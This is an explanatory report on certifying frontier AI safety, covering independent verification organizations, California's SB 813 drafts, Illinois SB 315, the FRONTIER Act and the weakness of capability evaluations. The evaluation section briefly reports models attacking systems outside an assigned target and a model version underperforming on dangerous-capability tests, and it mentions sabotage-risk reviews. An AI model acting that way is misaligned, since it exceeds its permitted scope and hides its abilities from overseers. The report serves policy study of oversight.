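# Defining certifiable safety practices for frontier AI while evaluation science is immature

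## What would an AI safety certificate attest, and who would issue it?

An AI safety certificate is a statement by an outside body that an AI developer, or a particular AI model, meets a stated criterion. Accountants make similar statements about company accounts, and testing laboratories make them about electrical goods. Such checks are new for the most capable AI models, whose developers until recently chose the tests, judged the results and announced the conclusions themselves. Some governments now authorize private bodies to check that work, and others plan to. But criteria for these checks are hard to write because researchers disagree about what the tests show, nobody has settled how much risk is acceptable, and there is little good evidence that protective measures work. It is not yet clear whether anyone can write criteria that are specific enough to check and still bear on safety.

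### The working vocabulary

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than one year behind the best. Laws often define frontier models by the computing power used to train them, which is easier to measure but only loosely related to what a model can do.

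A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially anything dangerous. For instance, an evaluator might ask the model questions about laboratory work with viruses and compare its answers with those of trained virologists.

Developers and regulators attach consequences to thresholds. A risk threshold is a stated level of risk, combining a harm's likelihood and severity, above which a developer must not proceed, such as a one-in-a-million chance each year that the model contributes to a thousand deaths. A capability threshold is a stated ability that triggers stronger safeguards once a model has it, such as the ability to guide someone with a biology degree through making a known pathogen. Capability thresholds stand in for risk thresholds because evaluators can at least test for an ability, while nobody can reliably measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

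A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Examples include filters that block dangerous requests, account monitoring, limits on who gets access, and security for the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model in private and remove most of its other protections. Testers probe safeguards by red-teaming, which means attacking them as a misuser would.

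A frontier AI framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and reduces severe risks. A typical framework lists capability thresholds, the evaluations that test whether a model has crossed one, and the safeguards required if it has. The developer writes the framework and, unless someone else has the right to check, also decides whether it has complied.

### Private certifiers under public license

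A certifier is any outside body that attests that a developer or model meets a criterion. Government agencies do this for aircraft and medicines. Under the AI proposals that American legislators have taken up, private organizations would certify, and government would decide which organizations may do so.

The idea dates from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), a preprint by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics. In a fuller paper, *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) attribute the weakness of existing AI regulation to two deficits. The technical deficit is that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn aims such as "safe" into technical requirements quickly. They therefore leave the details to industry standards bodies, whose committees consist largely of engineers employed by the companies that will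 apply the standard. The democratic deficit is that these private individuals then make choices about values and trade-offs without being accountable to voters.

Hadfield and Clark propose that a government set the required outcomes, which may be metrics, such as an accident rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as the absence of unjustified discrimination in hiring. Private regulators earn licenses by showing that their methods achieve these outcomes. Every company in the regulated field must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch. Regulators therefore compete on cost and efficiency. In theory, quality stays fixed because the government audits the results and can suspend or revoke licenses. Hadfield and Clark expect the competition to draw money and talent into inventing better methods of oversight, which they think public agencies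 are badly placed to do.

All of this depends on an observable outcome, such as car accidents. There is no accident rate for the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon, so Hadfield and Clark fall back on the principle that a licensed red-teaming company's work should warrant high confidence that a model is not vulnerable to state-of-the-art attempts to extract such help. A group of experts would decide what "high confidence" and "not vulnerable" mean, and would add specific requirements or metrics as it learned. Hadfield and Clark are candid about the immature science, but under their proposal the criterion for the first license would be the experts' own interpretation of the principle.

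*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme and credits Hadfield and Clark as a main inspiration. A legislature empowers a commission to license private bodies that are technically credible and independent of the industry. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards and annually audits the developers that opt in. Certified developers are protected from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when a customer misuses their model to harm someone else. The protection does not cover developers that were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from a developer's own use of its models. If the commission revokes a body's license, every developer under that body immediately loses its protection. Ball intends this to deter developers from crowding into the most lenient body.

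In regulatory markets the government specifies the outcome, but in Ball's version the certifier writes the standard. The commission would have no broad power to make rules and would mainly check whether the certifier is technically capable. Ball suggests that lawmakers could add numerical targets later, when data on incidents exist.

Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, turned this proposal into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Fathom calls the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private certifiers or assessors that a government has licensed or designated. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets outcome-based safety standards, competing IVOs verify whether AI systems meet them, and companies that pass earn a mark of trust and some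 legal benefit. The benefit may be a rebuttable presumption, under which a court sides with the company unless the injured party proves otherwise. Fathom first presented the system as voluntary, but by mid-2026 it held that participation should be compulsory where the stakes are catastrophic and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property.

How much the government decides depends on how the law is written. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026), a bill to license IVOs, the applicant proposes the definition of acceptable risk, the metrics and the target levels, and a state commissioner judges whether the plan is adequate.

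All these schemes are based on the beliefs that legislators know less about frontier models than the people who build them, and that fixed rules age quickly. As an example of the second, Ball notes that developers found they could make a finished model much better at hard problems by training it further through trial and reward. Many legal thresholds written before this discovery would have missed the resulting "reasoning" models, although these were plainly at the frontier. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* contrasts legislatures, which are slow by design, with IVOs that would have to keep revising their methods. It cites the precedent of Underwriters Laboratories, which tested and certified smoke alarms and other consumer goods in the twentieth century.

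Smoke alarm testing is a less close precedent than it looks, because a laboratory can fill a room with smoke, while frontier AI has no comparably direct test of safety. Legislators' lack of technical knowledge is a strong reason to keep testing methods out of statutes, but a weaker one for thinking that private certifiers will know what to require. Experts who work close to the technology know more than legislators, but nobody yet knows what the right requirements are. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write that people now envision such an organization as a licensed, independent body of experts that assesses whether an AI system meets specific criteria for safety, risk and trustworthiness, though a footnote adds that these criteria are not yet fully established.

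### What a certificate can be about

Part of the trouble is that people use "auditing," "evaluation," "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably for activities with different aims, as Bogen (2025) found in *Assessing AI*, so it helps to ask exactly what someone is vouching for.

A certificate may attest to the certifier's competence. A government vouches for that when it licenses an independent verification organization (IVO), but the license alone gives no information about any model. Under California's 2026 law, an organization earns its IVO designation by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar and colleagues point out that no developer has to use an IVO.

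A certificate may instead cover a developer's processes, such as who can approve a release, what staff must test beforehand and what they must write down. Such requirements are called process-based criteria, and they make up most of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Under the standard, a business must adopt an AI policy, set objectives, assess impacts and keep documentation, but Hadfield and Clark observe that the business itself supplies all the technical detail.

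A certificate may instead report a model's measured results, such as the share of dangerous requests that the model refuses. A criterion that requires a certain result but leaves the method open is called outcome-based. Measured results apply only to what the assessor tested. Kalkar and colleagues would limit every finding to a particular version, use and setting, and require a new review after an update. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

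Finally, a certifier can attest that a developer's claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power it used to train a model. Brundage and colleagues reserve the word "verification" for this. It is probably the easiest of these tasks to do well, given access to the right records. Its value depends entirely on the claim, since a developer can truthfully say it tested a model for biological risk even if the test was very poor.

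Some of this work produces new facts, and some weighs existing ones. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, does both. It produces new facts when it tests a model for dangerous capabilities, but when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it weighed evidence that came largely from Anthropic. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thinks the two kinds of work require such different skills that one organization should not necessarily do both, and he finds it strange that writing on AI audits so often conflates them.

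The most important distinction for certification is between compliance and adequacy. A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what its own framework or the law requires. An adequacy assessment is a judgment of whether the framework and safeguards would be good enough if the developer followed them perfectly. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) makes the same distinction and argues for compliance reviews, which Anthropic and the AI company G42 had by then committed to commissioning.

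Suppose a framework promises a biology evaluation before every release. A compliance auditor checks for a dated record of the evaluation. An adequacy assessor judges whether the evaluation would have caught a dangerous model, and what the developer would have done next. Compliance audits are the natural product for a young certification industry because the framework itself supplies the standard, while there is no agreed standard for judging adequacy. Fathom wants IVOs to go further by examining the models with their own tools, as in a crash test, rather than confirming that developers do what they claim. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover both compliance and adequacy, and concede that this requires meaningful standards to audit against.

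Two further terms describe the support for an adequacy judgment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An assurance level rates how much access and evidence an assessor had, and therefore how much the assessor can conclude.

### Concrete and meaningful criteria

A criterion is concrete if competent assessors with the same evidence reach the same verdict. It is meaningful if learning that a developer meets it gives good reason to think the risk is lower. A criterion can have either quality without the other.

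A hypothetical rule might require a developer to ask a model at least 1,000 questions about dangerous biology before release and keep a record of the answers. Any two assessors who read the record would agree on whether the developer complied. But the developer could comply and release the model even if it answered every question correctly and in detail.

A second invented rule reads, "The safeguards must stop a determined attacker from getting serious help with a biological weapon." A model that meets this rule certainly poses less risk, but assessors can disagree about whether a model meets it. Suppose two assessors read that thirty skilled testers spent two weeks trying to break through the safeguards and failed. One may be satisfied, while the other objects that a determined attacker has longer than two weeks. Both have read the evidence correctly, and they disagree because the rule doesn't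 specify how much effort the safeguards must withstand.

Real criteria fall into both patterns. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for generative AI that requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer, with at least 500 test questions of each type. A developer can tell exactly whether its model meets the standard, but they note that the standard's effect on the quality of AI systems remains unknown. Their own licensing principle for biological weapons has the opposite problem.

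In practice, a criterion that assessors cannot apply consistently tends also to lose its connection to risk, and the reverse. If assessors can disagree about whether a criterion is met, a certificate records one assessor's reading, and a developer that chooses its certifier can look for a generous one, which leaves the criterion with little of its intended meaning. If the criterion is exact, developers may meet its letter without reducing risk as intended, which is called box-ticking compliance. Both qualities come in degrees, so a certifier will usually have to give up some of one for more of the other. This choice is hardest where harm would be severe and there is little experience of it.

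Suppose a developer wants to release a frontier model that, according to the developer's own evaluations, can give a person without advanced training real help in making a dangerous pathogen. The developer has added filters, account monitoring and security for the weights, and it asks a licensed IVO to certify that these safeguards against biological misuse are adequate. The IVO must answer yes or no based on the developer's framework and test results and a few weeks of access to the model.

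## What have lawmakers written down as the standard so far?

No American statute yet defines what the IVO in that example should look for. Legislators in several states and in Congress want outsiders to check frontier developers, but their bills set the standard in different ways. Some ask the certifier to propose one. Others tell a public body to write one later, or hold each developer to the framework it has already published. California's legislature tried several of these approaches in one bill, so its drafts are a good place to see what each would have required and why people objected.

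### California's SB 813, version by version

Senate Bill 813 began in February 2025 as a bill on how long occupational therapists should keep client records. In March, its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the whole text with a scheme for certifying AI. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces that version and later ones, along with the votes and final arguments.

Under the March 2025 version, the state's Attorney General would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations," an earlier name for IVOs. An applicant would have to submit a plan for auditing developers and for reducing severe risks, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and models that act autonomously. The Attorney General would approve a plan if it ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk," but could not modify a plan that fell short. The bill did not define that phrase.

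The draft that offered developers the most in return for a certificate also had one of the vaguest criteria for granting it. If someone sued a developer over an injury or property damage, the developer could have raised an affirmative defense, which defeats a claim even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. The developer would have had to prove in court only that the model held a certificate when the harm occurred. Only intentional misconduct would have removed the defense, so the protection was close to immunity.

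McNerney narrowed the legal benefit of certification within weeks. Under the May 2025 version, a certificate would have created only a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The Attorney General would also have had to set minimum requirements for certifiers' plans. The Senate Appropriations Committee warned that the presumption might lead to more lawsuits and make cases more complex, at a cost of about $10,500 for each eight-hour court day. The committee held the bill on May 23, which stopped it for the year.

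The January 2026 version of the bill dropped the presumption, and no later version restored it. A new state commission would now designate the certifiers, which the bill called IVOs for the first time. Of all the drafts, this one came closest to specifying numerical standards. For each risk it meant to verify, an applicant had to submit a plan containing a definition of acceptable risk, measurable metrics, target levels with the data behind them, and a protocol for checking that models continued to meet the targets. Minnesota's SF 4636 takes the same approach. Under the January draft, the commission could accept or refuse the plan but could not alter it. A designation lasted three years, and the commission could revoke it if a model the IVO had verified caused a material harm of the type the IVO was supposed to guard against.

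Two assessors can at least check a metric with a target level and agree on the result. But the January draft did not require IVOs to choose the same definition of acceptable risk, or even similar ones, and developers could choose their IVO. The commission would have had to reject lenient IVOs when they applied, so it needed its own view of how much risk was acceptable. The bill rested on the assumption that the commission's members could form one. The Senate passed this version by 31 votes to 7 on January 27.

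By June, McNerney had reversed the arrangement so that the state would write the standards and auditors would apply them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July 1 hearing, describes a seven-member commission that would publish two tiers of standards. A "minimum compliance standard" would test whether an AI system met the safety, reliability and security requirements of existing state law. An "advanced safety standard" would test whether a system substantially exceeded the minimum, reflected emerging best practices and achieved "demonstrable outcomes." Ordinary AI auditors could apply the minimum standard, while IVOs, which the committee called "effectively super-auditors," would apply the advanced one.

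The minimum standard would probably have added little for frontier models. California's main law on them, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with its own framework. Complying with state law therefore largely means doing what the developer itself promised, so what a compliance standard tests depends on what each developer chose to promise.

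That left the advanced standard to address safety. The commission had to include criteria for judging whether safeguards were adequate and whether a model's risk was "appropriate" given its purpose, its foreseeable misuse, the people affected, and the severity and likelihood of harm. These considerations are sensible, but the list doesn't indicate how to weigh them. In July the committee added a requirement that the criteria be "objective and clearly defined." The commission would have had to work out how to meet that requirement for risks such as biological misuse, where experts had no agreed answer.

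This version of SB 813 would also take effect only if a second bill, AB 1405, became law. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was to set up a state registry of independent AI auditors. The two lawmakers presented the bills as a pair, with AB 1405 supplying the auditors and SB 813 the standards.

### The objections

The California Chamber of Commerce focused on who would write the standards. It argued that no seven people could know enough to judge technical standards and audit methods for all the fields that use AI, including health care, finance, transport and education. Established standards organizations bring together thousands of specialists and take years to reach consensus. The Chamber also asked whether the commission's standards would be advisory or would become regulations in practice, without the public notice, evidence and court review that California requires for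 regulations.

The complaint about expertise is strong, especially for frontier models, because the relevant specialists are few and mostly work for developers. But the Chamber's preferred alternative would leave the choices to the industry-staffed committees that Hadfield and Clark criticize, and the process takes so many years that the models would be long out of date by the time it finished.

TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, was more worried about conflict between states. It pointed to an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut, each with its own assumptions, and predicted that developers would face several sets of "best practices" that might be technically incompatible. This is a real problem if states write detailed requirements, which is a reason for a state to keep its requirements minimal.

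Four industry groups that opposed AB 1405, including the Chamber and TechNet, wrote in a joint letter that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent." They said it lacked standard audit procedures, rules for auditors' professional conduct, and the resources for complex audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took this seriously because audit requirements had repeatedly been dropped from California's AI bills. An earlier draft of the 2025 transparency act had required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the enacted version did not. Bills on companion chatbots and on bias in health care had lost similar clauses. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of any framework for deciding who may audit, what standards auditors must apply, and how to keep them independent and competent.

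Some supporters had meanwhile begun asking for more than California was considering, and developers' willingness to accept a binding standard had grown faster than anyone's ability to write one. In 2024 Anthropic had written that it was not obvious which standards AI systems should have to meet, and that the way to find out was to build a prototype testing regime. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory third-party testing of the largest models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wanted models that did not meet "high standards of safety" kept off the market.

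The July committee amended the bill to give the legislature two of the commission's appointments, tell the commission to align its work with existing frameworks where practicable, and suggest that working groups of specialists could develop individual standards. It also added a sentence on lawsuits that remained in the final law.

Cost may have mattered as much as the arguments about the bill. The Assembly Appropriations Committee expected ongoing costs, probably tens of millions of dollars, much of it to pay AI experts to turn the working groups' advice into standards. Legislators removed the expensive and contested parts and passed the rest, although some commentary in August 2026 treated the bill as dead. The August amendments abolished the commission, deleted both tiers of standards, cut the link to AB 1405, and gave the remaining duties to the Government Operations Agency, an existing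 department.

Lawmakers changed the definition of a "covered AI audit" days before passing the bill. On August 24 the term still meant an audit of whether an AI system or model met minimum safety, reliability or security requirements under state law. Two days later it meant an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law, which shifted the focus from the model to the company's procedures. On August 30 the Assembly approved the bill by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate by 37 to 0. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9.

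### What California enacted

The signed text, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets out a process for deciding who is competent to assess a model, but no standard for what makes a model safe. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish application requirements for IVOs, criteria for designating them, and procedures for suspending or removing them.

An applicant must give its qualifications and list the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The agency must then consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, and is independent. These requirements resemble those in the January draft, except that applicants no longer have to define acceptable risk or commit to target levels. The June and July drafts also included an item on whether an IVO could verify that a model had reached, and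 would maintain, an appropriate level of risk, but that item was removed in August as well. An organization can now qualify by showing that it knows how to study risk, without showing how it would decide that a risk is low enough.

The law's independence rules allow a developer to pay an IVO to assess it at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The August 24 draft had ruled out any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company under assessment. The final text keeps the ban on operational and management dependence but requires only that financial relationships not affect the IVO's judgment.

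The grounds for losing a designation changed too. Under the January text, the commission could act against an IVO because a model it had verified caused harm, or because its methods had become obsolete. The signed law requires the agency to consider misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, departures from "appropriate standards," and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. Serious misjudgments could still fall under that last ground, but the agency would look mainly at how the IVO had behaved and less at what happened to the models it assessed.

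The state may also not learn what IVOs find. Each must report annually on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application. The January draft would also have required aggregated assessment results and a judgment of whether existing evaluations and safeguards were adequate. That information would have helped anyone trying to write a better standard later.

The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the law as a framework that is voluntary for developers and takes effect on January 1. The agency must convene working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, to help identify standards, and must report the groups' findings to the legislature. Any California standard for safe models will probably start with these groups, though the law does not require them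 to produce one.

In a lawsuit claiming that an AI system caused harm, the law treats an audit done under a standard identified through it as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court may therefore consider the audit and decide how much weight to give it. This falls well short of the affirmative defense of March 2025, and a court might well have admitted such evidence without the clause.

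The effect of this wording is hard to predict for two reasons. First, it refers to an audit that someone has performed, not one the developer has passed, so presumably the other side could point to a bad result. Second, it depends on "a standard identified under this chapter," which the law never defines. The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs, but the text does not make clear who identifies a standard for auditing a developer, or when a standard counts as identified. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, raised this problem in its final letter of opposition. It feared that companies would come to feel they had to buy voluntary audits, and it called a state system of IVOs premature while the market for AI assurance was still developing.

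The law's incentives also differ somewhat from what its supporters wanted. Anthropic distinguished AI audits, which check internal controls, from the work of IVOs, which would test the models themselves and "check the homework" of developers. The law's definitions support that distinction. But the clause on lawsuits refers to audits, and the law defines a covered AI audit as an examination of controls and processes. On a plain reading, a developer that pays for a careful technical assessment of its model may gain less legal benefit than one that pays for an audit of its controls and processes.

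Suppose the IVO in the earlier biology example holds a California designation. The agency will have examined the IVO's staff, independence and proposed benchmarks. If the IVO then declares the safeguards adequate, it is using its own definition of "adequate," and the state has taken no position on whether the declaration is true. The state must also post a notice online that its published criteria do not endorse any AI system or model.

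Dropping the state-defined outcomes may have been necessary to pass any bill. The Senate's August 30 analysis listed only one opponent, the Business Software Alliance, whereas several trade groups had objected at the July hearing. Fathom, which sponsored the bill and argues for state-defined outcomes, still supported it without them. Of the problems the committee identified in July, the law specifies who may audit and begins to address independence, but it leaves open what standards an auditor must apply.

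### Illinois, Connecticut and Virginia

Illinois uses a safety standard that developers write themselves instead of setting its own. Its legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, with public support from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Governor JB Pritzker indicated that he would sign it. By October, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI, listed Illinois, California and New York among the states that had enacted frontier AI legislation.

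According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Illinois's SB 315 covers large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, securing its models and managing their use inside the company. Most of this mirrors California's transparency act, but Illinois also requires each large developer to hire a third party to audit its compliance every year.

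The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work and must report whether the developer has substantially complied. The report describes any material departure and the reason for it, and assesses internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. It also names the people involved, describes the method, and explains how the auditor handled conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can see the report, and the developer must publish a summary.

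These requirements are concrete enough that a competent auditor could apply most of them now. They almost entirely concern compliance, so a developer with a weak framework can still get a clean report. SB 315 tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," a phrase from financial accounting, where professional bodies have spent decades writing such standards. The industry letter against AB 1405 said that AI auditing had no comprehensive equivalent. An Illinois auditor will therefore know what to check but will have to decide alone how much evidence is enough.

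Connecticut's 2026 law, SB 5, creates a pilot program for up to five IVOs, starting in July 2027. Virginia has gone no further than a study. Neither state has had to set a market-wide criterion for frontier models, and both can wait to see what California's agency publishes.

### The FRONTIER Act's two checks

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill for discussion under which a licensed IVO would both check large developers' compliance and judge whether their frameworks were adequate. The bill that followed separated the two tasks. Obernolte introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

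The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts frontier developers by size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Both must publish and comply with a framework that meets minimum requirements set by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

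Every large developer, including very large ones, would have to hire a third party to audit its compliance each year. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence" but no government license. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The report must cover almost the same items as the Illinois list, with one difference in wording. The federal auditor works from generally accepted "approaches" and methods, while the Illinois list uses "standards" instead of "approaches." Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

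Developers that breach their framework face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. The penalties give a compliance audit some force, but they also give cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework modest, because a framework with fewer commitments is harder to breach. The minimum requirements would limit how modest it could be, depending on how demanding the Under Secretary made them.

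To address that weakness, the second check requires a very large developer to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO must continuously assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate to reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," which the bill defines by weighing a model's expected benefits against its risks. The assessment covers both the models the developer releases and those it uses only internally.

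At least every six months, the IVO reports to the government and the developer at the same time, listing any deficiencies and the corrections it recommends. The developer has fourteen days to tell the IVO what it has done or will do about them. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate, and the developer must pass the opinion to the Under Secretary. If the IVO concludes that new information, such as a previously unnoticed ability, overturns an earlier favorable finding, it must file a supplemental report within seven days. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

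On paper this is a real adequacy assessment, with much better access than anything in California's law. The IVO can request unredacted records, staff and systems, and must state in its report any material limit on what it could see. The standard for adequacy is less clear. As in California and Minnesota, each license applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The Under Secretary can grant the license only after finding every element of the plan adequate, and has 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules and minimum requirements for assessments. California gave its agency nearly sixteen months to decide only who is qualified. The bill allows for an early shortage of IVOs, since the duty to hire one starts no earlier than a year after the government licenses an IVO with room for a client.

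An unfavorable opinion would not by itself stop a release. The bill penalizes a very large developer for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access, ignoring deadlines or misleading the government, but it contains no explicit penalty for declining to follow the IVO's recommendations. Unless the risk is imminent, the main consequences are that officials know about the problem and the public can read a redacted report. This disclosure could still be powerful, particularly if someone is later harmed and sues.

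Developers would get no protection in such a lawsuit, but a licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The exception is when the IVO's willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury, which the injured person must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Ball's proposal and the early drafts of SB 813 had offered developers legal protection as a reason to seek certification. The FRONTIER Act compels the largest developers, so it doesn't need to attract them. But it depends on organizations being willing to sign an opinion about catastrophic risk, and a single lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt any of these organizations. With this immunity, fear of being sued, which helps keep accountants careful, would do little to keep IVOs careful. The government would have to supply most of the discipline through its power to revoke licenses.

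The July text would also have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for third-party audits of catastrophic risk. That would probably have displaced the annual audits in Illinois. California's law might have survived, because it places no duty on developers.

Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards. The bill would still have a regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The article compares it with two newer proposals, and none of the three is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would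 also create an evaluation regime.

The executive branch is moving faster than any of them. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. That is a year before California must publish its criteria for a qualified IVO.

### Who is checked, against what, and with what effect

| Text | Who is checked | Against what | Legal effect |
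|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Developers that seek a certificate | The certifier's plan, with the Attorney General's approval | Affirmative defense in injury and property claims |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Developers that seek a certificate | The certifier's plan, subject to state minimum requirements | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
| SB 813, January 2026 | Developers and deployers that volunteer | The IVO's own definition of acceptable risk, metrics and targets | No benefit in lawsuits |
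| SB 813, July 2026 | Companies that volunteer | Two tiers of standards from a state commission | Audit relevant in court, not conclusive |
| SB 813 as signed, September 2026 | IVO applicants; developers only if they choose | For IVOs, competence and independence; for developers, no set safety standard | Audit relevant in court, not conclusive |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The act's requirements, including the developer's own framework | State officials can see the report; public summary |
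| FRONTIER Act, July 2026: compliance audit | Large and very large developers | The developer's own framework | Public report; daily fines for breaching the framework |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026: adequacy assessment | Very large developers | "Acceptable" risk mitigation, by methods the IVO proposes and the government approves | Reports to government and public; no shield for the developer, near-immunity for the IVO |

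## What can today's tests show about a model and its safeguards?

California's law and the FRONTIER Act both leave IVOs to propose their own benchmarks and methods, so an IVO's judgment can be no better than the tests available. Today's tests can show fairly well that a model can do something dangerous. They are much weaker evidence that it can't, or that its safeguards will stop people who try to get past them. But a safety certificate usually depends on claims that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that its safeguards are reliable.

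### How a capability evaluation works

An evaluator starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. The evaluator then chooses proxy tasks that resemble parts of the harmful activity, draws out the model's best performance on them, scores the results, and infers what the scores mean for risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, contains a full example for biological weapons.

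One of Anthropic's threat models concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. A model crosses the capability threshold if it would significantly help them. Tests don't cover routes to harm that nobody has thought of. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company now checks whether a model that is stuck on a hard hacking exercise will attack systems outside its assigned target. OpenAI built that test only after a security incident involving its earlier models.

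Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they need proxies. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two long planning tasks about acquiring a pathogen, a set of virology questions with images, and a task to design DNA fragments that would get past gene-synthesis companies' screening. It also had experts develop attack scenarios with the model and rate the model's contribution from 0 to 4.

For most of this work, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model without the usual safeguards against harmful requests. The released version would have refused many of the tasks, so its scores would have understated the model's ability. Even the earlier version occasionally refused or underperformed.

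Anthropic had set a threshold for each automated test and would consider a score above it notable. The threshold for the planning tasks was 0.80, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. For the virology questions, it was the average score of human experts, 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. On the DNA task, the lower of two levels of concern required designs that met all five grading criteria for each of ten pathogens, and the model met all five for only one pathogen.

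No formula converts these numbers into a level of risk. Anthropic concluded that the model's abilities "may cross" the threshold, acknowledged that it was difficult to be fully confident, and applied the stronger safeguards as though they had. The expert ratings show how much judgment this involves. Two chemistry experts found the model's help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third rated it 0, meaning it gave no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search. With so few reviewers, replacing one could change the result.

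### Whether the tasks measure the danger

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports a claim about what the tester wants to measure. A written exam on the rules of the road, for instance, has little construct validity as a test of steering. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of construct validity in 445 language model benchmarks. The Oxford-led team searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and had 29 experts examine the benchmarks that qualified.

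Almost every paper had some weakness. About 78 percent defined what their benchmark measured, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, including definitions of "harmlessness." Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Without these, readers can mistake luck for a real difference. On a test of 100 questions, chance typically moves a score near 50 percent by about five percentage points.

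Some of the faults are easy to miss. A benchmark that borrows questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators will contain simple numbers, so a high score does not predict how a model handles large ones. When two of the reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, which suggests that an IVO's judgment of a test's validity would also depend on the assessor.

Tests for dangerous capabilities often receive more care than the published academic benchmarks covered by the review, but they have the same problem. Anthropic now doubts its own DNA task because the automatic scoring may reject designs that would work and accept designs that would not produce a functioning virus, and it plans to drop the test. If a statute had named the test as a criterion two years ago, every developer might still have to run it.

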